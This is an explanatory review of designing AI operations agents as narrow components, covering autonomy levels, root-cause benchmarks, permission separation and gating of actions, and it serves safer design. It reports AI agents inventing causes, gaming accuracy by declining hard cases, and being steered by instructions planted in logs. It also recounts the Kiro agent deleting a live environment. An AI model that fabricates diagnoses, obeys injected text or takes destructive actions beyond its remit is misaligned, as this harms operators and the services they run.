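# Splitting autonomous operations agents into narrow components with staged human fallback

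## What is an operations agent, and what does it mean to split one?

An operations agent is an AI system that keeps a computer service running properly. It watches for faults, works out their cause, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Online shops, banks and cloud providers have long left this work to on-call engineers, who answer alarms at any hour, and to the scripts those engineers write. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to hand parts of this work to large language models, which can read log files, repair guides and old incident reports as well as numerical measurements.

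The wider field is called AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, points out that people use the term both for a program that summarises alerts and for one that repairs failed hardware on its own. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), reserves the word "agentic" for systems with at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a stored record of the investigation so far, repeated choice of what to look at next, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. A fixed pipeline takes the same path through every incident, whereas an agent can look elsewhere when its first check is inconclusive.

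One model can do all of this in a single loop, or a designer can divide the work among components with different inputs, tools or permissions. The designer then has to decide whether simpler code, a more restricted mode, or a person takes over when a component fails or has low confidence.

### One incident, from release to recovery

Zhao and colleagues give a typical example. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache, a store of recently used data in memory, with no size limit. As memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to look for memory it can free, and payment calls that arrive during a pause have to wait. The checkout service, which makes those calls, times out on the slow ones and retries them, adding load to a payment service that is already behind. Latency rises until the company breaches its service-level objective, a target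 such as "99.9% of payments finish within one second", and customers abandon their orders.

A fault is a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, here the unbounded cache. A symptom is an observable result of the fault, such as the latency alert. An incident is the whole period in which the service violates its objective or credibly threatens to, so this one arguably began before the breach. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause practically, as the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted. By that definition, the root cause here is the release. The root cause need not be in the component with the most alarming graph. In this incident the checkout service, which was retrying, might well look worse than the payment service.

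Handling the incident takes five steps. Detection establishes that behaviour is abnormal, when it became so and how severe the problem is. Diagnosis explains the mechanism and cites evidence for it. Here it includes grouping alerts and ranking suspects, which Zhao and colleagues treat as separate stages. Decision determines whether to act and how, actuation makes the change, and verification checks that the service has recovered.

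Much of the literature folds the last three steps into one, called mitigation or remediation, but they go wrong in different ways. Restarting a pod (one running copy of the payment service) would empty the cache and lower latency for a while but leave the fault in place. Rolling back the release would remove the fault. Either action can also do damage. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a restart that corrupts work in progress on a service that holds state, and a rollback of a healthy copy that cuts capacity just as demand peaks. The paper therefore treats deciding whether to intervene as a separate problem from proposing an action, with four possible answers: execute, escalate, gather more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

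Verification should be a separate step because a deployment tool reports success as soon as the old version is running, but the service has not recovered until latency is back within the objective and the queues of delayed payments have drained. Such a measurable condition is called a postcondition.

### The same incident handled two ways

A single operations agent is one language model running in one loop. It can query a service's telemetry (the logs, metrics, traces and events the service emits about itself) and change what is deployed. In a latency incident, for example, an alert starts the loop. The model reads traces, which record the path of individual requests, and finds that the delay is in the payment service. It then checks memory, lists recent releases, selects the newest one and rolls it back. Finally, it checks the latency graph and closes the incident.

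This arrangement is compact and loses no information between steps. Because one model with one working memory does both diagnosis and verification, an early wrong guess also carries through from one to the other. The model can also change production while it is still reading logs.

A split system might divide the same incident like this:

| Step | Component | What it can read | What it can do | What it hands on |
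|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Statistical model | Latency and error metrics | Raise an alert | Start time and severity |
| Diagnosis | Language model | Telemetry and deployment history | Run queries | Suspected release, evidence, confidence |
| Decision | Language model or rule table | The diagnosis and a list of permitted actions | Request one action or call a person | "Roll back this release" |
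| Actuation | Fixed code | The request and the current deployment | Move one service back one version | A record of the earlier state |
| Verification | Fixed code | Latency and queue length | Confirm recovery, trigger an undo or call a person | The outcome |

Only the actuating component has write access, the permission to change the system. The others have at most read access. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar division for Azure's network, with intake, planning, execution and verification agents.

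Suppose the diagnosing component wrongly identifies the checkout service as the cause. It cannot change the checkout service, so the mistake does no harm at that point. But the deciding component, which receives only the finding, may request more checkout capacity, which would send more retries to a payment service that already cannot handle the ones it has. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the general risks of multi-agent designs, in which small errors in one agent's output spread as other agents build on them.

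### The loop that came first

The division into steps is older than language models. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told an audience from the US National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the main obstacle facing the computer industry. IBM published a manifesto that October. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) date IBM's "autonomic computing" programme from Horn's speech. The name alludes to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention.

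*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the design that engineers still use. An autonomic manager controls a managed element, such as a database or a server, through four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge, so the design is usually abbreviated MAPE-K. In IBM's slides *Autonomic Computing* (2004), the manager reads the element's state through a "sensor" and changes it through an "effector", which is the same distinction as today's read and write access. Monitoring corresponds to detection, analysis to diagnosis, planning to decision and execution to actuation. The design has no separate function for verification, so the next round of monitoring has to do it.

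Kephart and Chess give an example close to the payment incident. An accounting system receives five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. A separate element, the "problem determiner", then uses log files and a map of dependencies to infer which of the three caused the fault. It sends a ticket to a human developer, who debugs the module. Restoring service before finding the cause would suit the payment incident too, provided the old release is still safe to run.

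Language models fit easily into this loop. In *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration*, Esposito, Bakhtin and colleagues (2025) give them a role in every step. They criticise an earlier design for merging analysis and planning, because this blurs the line between what the system found and what it proposes to do. They also propose an "autonomic threshold", under which the agent may carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions freely but must stop and alert a person once a plan contains too many high-risk ones. The paper does not evaluate the proposal, and its sample risk classes show how hard it is to sort actions by risk, since putting a service back into operation appears under both medium and high risk.

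The MAPE-K loop divides the work into four functions but doesn't specify what each one is permitted to do. Kephart and Chess placed all four inside one manager, and nothing in the diagram stops the analysis function from using the effector. The designer decides whether to divide anything else, including permissions.

### Four things that "split" can mean

The simplest way to split an agent is to call one model several times with different prompts, such as one for a log analyst role and another for a reviewer role. Al-Refai and colleagues call these roles personas. If every call uses the same model and the same evidence, the calls will tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers call an error common-cause when several components go wrong together because they share a model, an input or an assumption. In the diagnosis system mABC, role-playing agents vote on the cause of a failure, and Zhao and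 colleagues judge that this voting reduces correlated error but does not eliminate it.

A narrow prompt also changes a model's instructions without removing its other abilities. A general model told to "read these logs and report anomalies" still retains what it learned in training about deployment commands, database migrations and shell scripts. If the surrounding program gives it a rollback tool, the "log analyst" can call that tool, perhaps because it misread something or because text in the logs steered it there. By contrast, a fixed threshold on a latency metric can only return an alert or nothing, whatever the input.

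Designers can also separate information by giving components different data. TrioXpert, a research system for incident analysis, processes metrics, logs and traces separately before combining the results. In the payment incident, a verifier that never receives the diagnosis has to judge recovery from latency and queue length alone, so a fluent but mistaken diagnosis cannot influence it. The drawback is that each component has only part of the evidence. A component that receives only the checkout service's logs can detect the timeouts but not the release that went out twenty minutes earlier, which is recorded in another component's data.

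The surrounding platform enforces separate permissions, regardless of what the model outputs. Zhao and colleagues recommend a broker, a program between the agent and the platform that checks each request against policy. They also recommend keeping passwords and general-purpose command shells out of the model's context. STRATUS, a research system for cloud repair, separates its read-only agents from the one that makes repairs. This separation works even when every component runs on the same model, because a component that reaches the wrong conclusion still can't act on it without the necessary credential.

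The last option is to use different models, or to replace a model with fixed code. COLA, which groups related alerts, uses statistical correlation for the easy cases and calls a language model only for ambiguous pairs. Fixed code is predictable but can still be wrong. Malik notes that rule-based automation fails silently when a problem falls outside the conditions its developers foresaw.

A system can combine these separations in any way, and a box-and-arrow diagram seldom shows which ones the system has. Zhao and colleagues consider several agents justified when the agents have different data, tools, permissions or responsibilities for validation, but they don't list different prompts as a reason.

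### Authority and capability

How much a system may do is separate from how its designers have divided it. Zhao and colleagues grade systems by the strongest action each one takes without a new human decision. The last column below shows their five levels applied to the payment incident.

| Level | The system may | People still | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data supplied to it | Interpret the result and act | Ranks the payment service as the top suspect |
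| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and make every change | Suggests a look at the latest release |
| L2, read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Approve the conclusion and every change | Traces the delay to memory and names the release |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or execute an action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise each change | Prepares the rollback and waits |
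| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions | Rolls back and checks recovery without asking |

Higher levels require more safeguards. A copilot must at least cite its evidence and state its uncertainty. A read-only investigator also needs a budget for queries and a rule for when to stop. At L4, the minimum includes a kill switch, postconditions, canaries (changes tried first on a small part of the service) and an action envelope (the set of actions, targets and limits within which the system may act alone).

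Other authors number their levels differently, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. On the IBM scale that Ganek and Corbi reproduce, a Level 3 system recommends actions for staff to approve and start, whereas in Malik's Azure paper it acts with no human involvement in approved categories of incident. Authors agree more about the conditions that apply at the highest level. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey with a four-level scale, also limits its closed-loop level to a narrow range of permitted actions, with automatic rollback and periodic audits.

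Authority differs from capability because either can change without the other. A ten-line script that restarts a process whenever memory runs low has the authority to change production but can't diagnose anything. Even the best model available can investigate but not change anything if its only connection is to a query interface. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show how a developer could run the same agent, with the same model, tools and environment, at any of five levels of autonomy.

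Zhao and colleagues' formal description of an agent has the same separation built into it. Leaving out the time index, they write the agent's next step *d* as

*d* ~ π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*), where *d* = *a* implies *a* ∈ *A*(allowed).

Here *B* is the agent's current weighing of candidate causes, *O* the observations so far, *G* the map of service dependencies, *K* operational knowledge such as repair guides, *T* the catalogue of tools, and *P* the policy and permissions. The step can be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. If it is an action *a*, it must belong to the set of actions the system may take without a new human decision. Further observations can sharpen *B*, and a better model can improve π, the rule that selects the step, but neither enlarges the set of allowed actions.

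Some researchers link autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as general capability advances, and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The link makes some sense, since nobody should let a system roll back releases if it cannot tell a bad release from heavy traffic. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns each capability level a maximum autonomy level and leaves the organisation to decide how much of that to allow. On this view, a high benchmark score is not by itself a reason to grant the maximum.

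The components of a split system can be at different levels. In the table above, the detector is at L0 and the diagnosing component is at L2, but the system as a whole is at L4 if its actuating component may roll back a release without being asked. Splitting concentrates the system's authority in that one component without lowering it. The component is small enough to inspect, but it takes its instructions from the others.

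### Where published systems stand

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operational systems built on language models and graded each by the strongest behaviour its authors had tested, not by what its architecture might allow. Fourteen advise (L1), six investigate with read access (L2), none works at L3, and two act within set limits (L4). Twelve of the systems perform diagnosis, where a wrong answer changes nothing in the service until somebody acts on it. Several, including mABC and TrioXpert, use multiple models or agents but still only advise.

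Nissist, one of the two that act, works from written troubleshooting guides. It executes the steps its engine supports and leaves the others to the on-call engineer. The paper's title calls it a copilot even though it executes steps itself, which is a good reason to grade systems by behaviour. It was tested with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, without an analysis of rollback. The other system, STRATUS, was tested on interactive benchmarks. Neither has a controlled production outcome, the survey's highest grade of evidence, so no measured comparison from a live service shows whether either one shortens outages or causes new ones. In the wider literature, Zhao and colleagues found such evidence for only one system, Narya, which predates the language-model systems. It predicts failures of cloud machines and picks from a small set of preventive actions.

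The empty row at L3 is odd, because a cautious company would presumably start by requiring approval before every action, and Zhao and colleagues recommend this as a stage on the way to a closed loop. Their counting rule may explain part of the gap, since it places a system tested at two adjacent levels at the higher one. Another part is that researchers tend to stop before changing a live system. One team had language models write repair scripts for supervised use but tested only whether the scripts worked, so the audit counts that system as advice.

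All but one of the 22 systems appeared between 2023 and 2025. Newer models would very likely diagnose better than the ones these systems used, but the counts would stay the same because they are based on the authority each system exercised in its tests.

The audit also covers only work published up to August 2026 with a described method and an evaluation, so agents with write access are probably more common in practice than the two in 22 it found. It does not include Malik's Azure networking paper, which reports a production deployment. It also omits two examples of autonomous incident response in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). One is Azure's site reliability engineering (SRE) agent. The other is a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra, where agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

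## How do the detecting and diagnosing components work, and where do they go wrong?

An operations agent has to detect and diagnose a problem before anyone can choose a remedy. Broadly defined, diagnosis also includes triage, which groups related alerts into one incident and finds its owner, and localisation, which works out where the fault lies. Many designs combine some of these jobs. A component can do one job well and still give the next component unsuitable input. The outputs and scores in the table follow Zhao and colleagues.

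| Stage | What goes in | What the component computes | What comes out | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Metrics, logs, traces | Distance from normal behaviour | Whether behaviour is abnormal, since when, how severe | Precision, recall, delay, false-alert rate |
| Triage | Alerts, service map, past incidents | Which alerts belong together and who should respond | An incident with a class, severity and owner | Grouping purity, routing accuracy, time to assign |
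| Localisation | Telemetry from before and during the incident | A suspicion score for each candidate | A ranked list of services, machines or changes | Top-k accuracy, mean reciprocal rank |
| Diagnosis | The ranked list, further queries, code, release history | Which mechanism fits the evidence | A causal account with evidence and uncertainty | Cause accuracy, evidence precision, calibration |

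### Detection

The simplest detectors compare each new reading with a healthy period. If a metric had mean μ and standard deviation σ during that period, a reading *x* scores

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

and the detector raises an alert once *z* passes a threshold. Suppose payment calls normally take 0.40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A reading of 0.65 seconds then scores 5, far outside ordinary variation. More elaborate detectors learn daily cycles, the way groups of metrics move together, or the usual order of log messages.

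Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems that trigger an alert. Precision is hard to keep high because the detector checks so many readings. A service with 5,000 metrics, each checked every minute, produces 7.2 million readings a day. A detector that wrongly flags one healthy reading in 100,000 would raise about 72 false alerts a day.

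Published scores can also overstate how well a detector works. Under a convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one minute of a long incident gets credit for all of it. A program that flagged one minute in twenty at random would get full credit for an hour-long incident 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues list point adjustment among the practices that have made weak detectors look competitive.

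The size of the stream is also the main reason language models are seldom used to monitor it. Zhao and colleagues find that using them to detect anomalies directly has brought mixed gains at high cost. The cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that diagnosed incidents with 69% accuracy for just under one cent each. Running it every minute on one application would cost about $13 a day. But each diagnosis took 69 seconds, so it would arrive after the next reading, whereas fixed code can score thousands of metrics almost at once.

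A language model is more useful after the alert, when there is less material to read and it is more varied. The model can choose which period to examine, connect the alert with a recent release or a repair guide, and pick the next query. It can also write detection rules in advance, which fixed code then applies.

### Triage and localisation

In the payment incident, triage might receive a latency alert from the payment service, a timeout alert from checkout and a warning about a growing queue of orders. Their timing and the service map suggest that they belong to one incident. If triage opens three incidents instead, the checkout team will study timeouts without seeing the memory graph that explains them. Grouping purity measures whether each group contains alerts from only one real incident. It would not reveal this mistake, because a component that puts every alert in its own group gets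 a perfect score.

Localisation ranks the possible causes of an incident, and its scores depend on how high the true cause is ranked. If the true cause is the payment service and it is ranked second, the result is a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3 accuracy, and the reciprocal rank is 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank is the average reciprocal rank over many incidents.

Statistical methods can also rank suspected components, and Bi and colleagues tested them on 90 recorded failures from eight public datasets. The best method, NSigma, ranks components by their largest *z*-score. It put a true cause first in 38.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking. When a component had run out of a resource such as memory or processor time, NSigma reached 62%, close to the 65% of a language model that received one package of evidence. On errors, outages, configuration faults and network breaks,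 NSigma fell to 15%, while language models that could run their own queries reached 67%. The evidence for those faults is mostly in logs, traces and platform events, which a score based on metrics doesn't cover.

A diagnostic method can miss a service that has stopped receiving requests. In a demonstration shop, the inventory service's network address pointed to no running copy, so every call from the shopping cart failed. Inventory logged no errors because it received no requests. Its request count fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, but NSigma, which looks for rises, ranked that metric 372nd out of 373. In the cart's logs, "connection refused" messages naming inventory had jumped from 43 to 609. A language model that could write its own database queries found these messages, confirmed that inventory's traffic had stopped, and identified the right service.

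### Who should choose the next query?

Designers have long tried to guide the diagnosing model with written procedures. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built standard operating procedures, the checklists that on-call engineers follow, into the agent's loop. Auxiliary agents removed noise, narrowed the search and signalled when the investigation could stop. On a testbed with injected faults, localisation accuracy rose from 35.50% for an unguided loop to 64.01%.

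That was an impressive gain in early 2025, and others developed the idea. In *RCAFlow*, Gao, Cai and Yang also guided their agents with workflows. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), RCAFlow converts troubleshooting documents into branching workflows, which a planner then executes.

More recent comparisons favour leaving the investigation to the model. Bi and colleagues rebuilt Flow-of-Action and tested it against three simple harnesses (software that connects a model to its data and tools). Averaged over mid-tier models from 2026, Flow-of-Action gave a true cause as its first answer in 53.3% of cases. A single model call with a package of evidence scored 65.3%, an agent that wrote database queries scored 72.8%, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 77.2%. mABC, in which role-playing agents vote, scored 15.6%, although it left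 many cases unanswered.

In the inventory case, the rebuilt Flow-of-Action chose a generic procedure that had no step for reading logs, and it blamed the cart. The comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage. In the original design, the alert names the type of fault, which determines the procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away part of the answer, and with one model the agent fell back on the generic procedure in 69 of 90 cases. They also didn't test the same agent without its procedures, so the fixed steps may not account for the whole gap. Their results also can't show whether the weaker models of 2025 would have needed the guidance.

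An independent study, *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested nine agent designs, all using the same Qwen model, on 500 faults injected into a train-booking application. Three general agents that investigated freely found the faulty service in 78% to 80% of cases, while five designs built specifically for this task found it in 43% to 53%. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of the general agents raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%.

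There is still a case for doing more in fixed code. *EviRCA* (2026) uses fixed code for detection and evidence extraction and calls the language model only for the final reasoning, arguing that free exploration of raw telemetry is expensive and unstable. Bi and colleagues' results partly support this. With GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model they tested, Codex scored between 62% and 76% on three runs over the same cases. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the range was only 86.7% to 87.8%. But selecting the evidence in advance also has a drawback. When Luna received a prepared package of evidence in a single call, 26% of cases failed in every one of the three runs, compared with 14% to 16% for the two agents that could search for more evidence.

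Written expertise also helps when it adds checks to an investigation without prescribing the path it takes. Lu and colleagues added a survey of the available data before the first query, a self-audit, and a test of the draft verdict against the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

These results count against dividing the diagnosing component into roles with a fixed order of work, but not against separating diagnosis from action. The successful agents needed freedom to query, and they all worked on recorded telemetry, with no live service to change.

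### Right answers without the reasoning

OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether agents can find the causes of 335 failures in more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The best agent solved 11.34% of them. That figure is out of date, but it is hard to say exactly how much agents have improved since. Bi and colleagues tested Codex on 14 of the OpenRCA cases, after screening out defective ones, and it named the right component 65.5% of the time. They scored only the location, whereas OpenRCA also requires the time the failure began. NSigma, which doesn't use a language model, reached 57.1% on the same 14 cases, so an easier question probably explains much of the gap between 11.34% and 65.5%.

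An agent can also name the correct cause by guessing. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) raises a similar problem with studies that score a diagnosis by how closely its text matches a reference answer, because a partly wrong explanation can still resemble the right one. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, scores the evidence as well as the answer and uses that score as a training reward. It cites a study of coding agents in which up to 23.2% of successful runs reached a correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process.

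OpenRCA 2.0 applies this stricter standard to operations. Its 500 cases come from faults injected into a train-booking system, a hotel site and a demonstration shop, and each case has labels for every step from fault to symptom. The benchmark tests different language models in the same reference agent, which queries the telemetry in a loop. Zhao and colleagues report that 76.0% of answers name a correct service, 61.5% have a verified causal path and 20.7% find the complete set of causes. With newer models, Bi and colleagues' querying agent scored 74.1% on naming a correct service, but they used only 12 cases and did not score the causal path.

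The low figure for complete sets matters because incidents often have more than one cause. In the payment incident, the unbounded cache slows the service and checkout's retries multiply the load. An agent that reports only the cache will prompt a useful rollback, but checkout's retries will still amplify the next slowdown.

ORCA-bench tests agents on 1,079 on-call tasks in a live system and gives them access to source code as well as telemetry. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases and that access to the code changed every score. All the tasks use one testbed, so the rate of invented causes could be quite different elsewhere.

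Lu and colleagues measured the causal path more finely. They compared each agent's map of the failure with a checked one, scoring the affected services separately from the links between them. If *E* is the agent's set of directed links and *E*\* the true set, the link score is

Edge F1 = 2|*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|).

An agent that lists payment and checkout correctly but draws the arrow backwards, from checkout to payment, scores zero on that link. Even when agents found the faulty service, their average link score never exceeded 0.67. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet made correct answers more common but left this score almost unchanged.

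The study also classified the mistakes in 154 failed runs of one general agent, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. A run could contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | How it might look in the payment incident | Qwen failures | Sonnet failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with a healthy period | Blaming a copy whose memory use is always high | 51.9% | 26.0% |
| No test of a claimed link | Assuming that checkout slowed payment | 68.3% | 54.0% |
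| Silence read as health | Clearing a crashed copy because it logs no errors | 44.2% | 30.0% |
| Loudest signal blamed | Choosing checkout for its many timeouts | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Early theory kept despite contrary evidence | Holding to "traffic surge" after order numbers prove flat | 34.6% | 28.0% |
| Invented state given as the cause | Reporting a condition outside the permitted list | 20.2% | 82.0% |

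Sonnet failed half as often as Qwen but invented a state in about 41 of its 500 runs, compared with about 21 for Qwen. A better model therefore makes fewer wrong diagnoses overall, but not fewer mistakes of every kind. Fixed code can easily block invented states by rejecting any cause that isn't on the list.

Real incidents may well be harder than these tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which supplied the cases for Lu and colleagues, warns that oversimplified benchmarks may have led researchers to overrate their methods. Its own benchmark keeps 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 injected faults. Injected faults also tend to be cleaner than gradual or overlapping ones.

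### What one component should hand to the next

Several of these mistakes are easier to prevent when components exchange structured records instead of free text. Zhao and colleagues recommend turning telemetry into typed facts, each tied to a particular thing and period. In the payment incident, one such fact might look like this:

| Field | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and version | Payment service, new release, all six copies | Acting on the wrong service or on a single copy |
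| Signal | Mean response time of 1.8 seconds | Confusing slow calls with failed ones |
| Time range | 14:20 to 14:35 | Blaming a change made after the symptoms began |
| Baseline | 0.4 seconds, from 13:00 to 14:00 | Treating an old peculiarity as new |
| Source | The saved metrics query and its result | Relying on a claim that nobody can check |
| Confidence | 0.98 that the rise is real | Treating noise as an established fact |

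Missing data needs its own record, because "no errors between 14:20 and 14:35" and "no logs arrived between 14:20 and 14:35" can look identical in a summary, and only the first suggests that the system is healthy. Any fixed format can also omit a detail that turns out to matter, so each fact should link to the original record. Raw log text may contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is another reason to pass along extracted fields instead of the text itself.

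*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that systems at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source exchange explicit requests and results, and that an agent's statement that it has finished a task never replace the record of the execution.

Zhao and colleagues advise keeping a set of competing hypotheses during diagnosis, not just a list of facts. For each hypothesis, they recommend recording the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others.

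Suppose the diagnosing component assigns a 50% chance to a surge in customers, 40% to the new release and 10% to a slow database. If it passes on only its best guess, the deciding component treats the payment service as overloaded and adds more copies. These start with empty caches, so latency falls and the queue drains. Verification succeeds and the incident closes. An hour later the new caches have filled, latency rises again, and the next investigation starts from a record that lists traffic as the cause.

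The full diagnosis would have included the release as an almost equally likely cause, and a way to test it. If a surge is the cause, memory use should rise with the number of distinct orders, excluding retries, which make ordinary demand look like a surge. If the release is at fault, memory use should rise even while orders stay flat. One read-only query would show which is right before anybody changed the service. Passing on only the best guess removes that option, and any error in the guess can grow as later components build on it.

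The percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about half of the diagnoses given a 50% chance turn out to be right. Repeating the diagnosis gives a rough check. Bi and colleagues found that results were right in some runs and wrong in others for about a third of cases with Luna and 7% to 8% with Sol. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to gather more evidence, but agreement is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right, because runs of the same model can make the same mistakes.

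When the data can't separate the remaining hypotheses, the component should report this and escalate. Zhao and colleagues argue that benchmarks should count this as correct. They also ask for the number of eligible cases and the number attempted, because a component can raise its apparent accuracy by declining difficult cases.

### When a wrong diagnosis still leads to a good remedy

A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to distinguish between causes that call for different actions. If a machine is failing, the cause may be its disk, memory or power supply, but moving the work to another machine restores the service in each case, and an engineer can find the broken part later.

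Narya takes preventive action on a cloud machine when it predicts that the machine is likely to fail. It needs to identify which measures help, but it doesn't need a full causal account of the failure. Zhao and colleagues credit Narya's narrow choice of actions for the strength of its evidence, which comes from a fifteen-month comparison in production.

Bi and colleagues' results suggest how often this tolerance could matter. When a machine was at fault, the agents mentioned that machine in 85% to 90% of runs but mostly wrongly blamed a program running on it. Service still recovers if the remedy is to restart the program on a different machine, but restarting it on the same machine leaves it exposed to the fault.

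The same remedy fails when the fault moves with the work. Moving the payment service to new machines would help only temporarily, as a restart would, because the unbounded cache would move with it.

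## How can the acting component be kept from making things worse?

Even in a split system, the acting component can restart a healthy database, roll back the wrong release or delete data, and it usually acts when the service is already having problems. Designers can restrict the component's access, check each request before it runs, reverse changes that fail, and keep every change small enough that a bad one does little damage.

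### Who holds write access

Under the rule of least privilege, each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires, so the diagnosing component in the payment incident has only read access. Read and write access are harder to separate when one tool provides both. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries traffic between services. An agent can query the mesh for routes and retries, but it can also redirect traffic or change timeouts through the same interface. A diagnosing component with unrestricted access to the mesh can therefore change production.

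An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 shows what can happen when a tool inherits the permissions of the person running it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that drew on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

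Amazon disputes that this was an AI failure. Its published reply attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. By its account, the event affected one service, the cost-reporting tool AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage false. In March, Fortune (2026) covered a run of later outages at Amazon. Internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but CNBC reported that this reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

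Both accounts of the Kiro incident agree that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, which is a good reason to give an agent a narrower role of its own. A role without permission to delete would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, whatever command it issued. Amazon also points out that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this is weaker protection because users can change the setting. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

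*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operations agent with much stricter roles. Its four components share three information stores, and each component has different access rights to them.

| Component | Job | Commands it may run on the service | Raw output | Task list | Compressed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans and tracks hypotheses | None | No access | Reads and writes | Reads |
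| Probe | Investigates | Read-only commands | Writes | Reads | No access |
| Executor | Makes repairs | Changes on an approved list | Writes | Reads | No access |
| Compressor | Condenses the output | None | Reads | No access | Writes |

The Observer decides what to do next but can't run commands. It sends investigations to the Probe and repairs to the Executor, which can request one round of checks from the Probe before it acts. The Compressor removes repeated log lines, summarises the rest and passes the result to the Observer.

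This arrangement limits the Observer's mistakes to bad instructions, but the Observer will miss any important log line that the Compressor drops. The Executor also writes its own repair commands, so an approved list that permits restarts may still let it restart the wrong service.

Yang and colleagues compared AOI with STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a test environment with 86 tasks. Both systems ran on the same small open model, Qwen3-14B. AOI solved 66.3% of the tasks and STRATUS 41.9%, counting a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded. On an average run, AOI solved 38.6% and STRATUS 22.1%. The average is more relevant to a component that changes a live service, because a successful run doesn't undo the damage from earlier failed ones.

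Comparing AOI with STRATUS can't show whether read-write separation produced much of the gain, as the paper claims it did. Both systems have some separation, since STRATUS also restricts its detecting and diagnosing agents to reading. AOI also compresses its evidence and keeps short summaries of earlier rounds alongside fuller output from the latest one. The component ablation, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, varies the training methods but leaves the separation in place.

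Another reason for doubt is that most of AOI's lead over STRATUS came from tasks that require no change to the service. AOI solved 21 more tasks in the best-of-five count, and 17 of those were about detection, localisation or root cause. On the 13 repair tasks, AOI solved three in an average run and STRATUS solved two. The benchmark's own single agent solved ten of them in one run, using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these scores counts damage, so they don't measure how safely each system repairs a fault.

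### Checking a request before it runs

Once a single component holds write access, designers can put a gate in front of it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, propose that the model never send commands at all. It sends an "intent", a structured request with a justification, and fixed code decides whether to carry it out. Let *i* be the intent, *J* its justification, *s* the true state of the system, *ŝ* the limited view that the model received, and *P* the policy. The gate executes the request only if

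*E*(policy)(*i*, *s*, *P*) = 1 and *E*(consistency)(*i*, *J*, *ŝ*) = 1.

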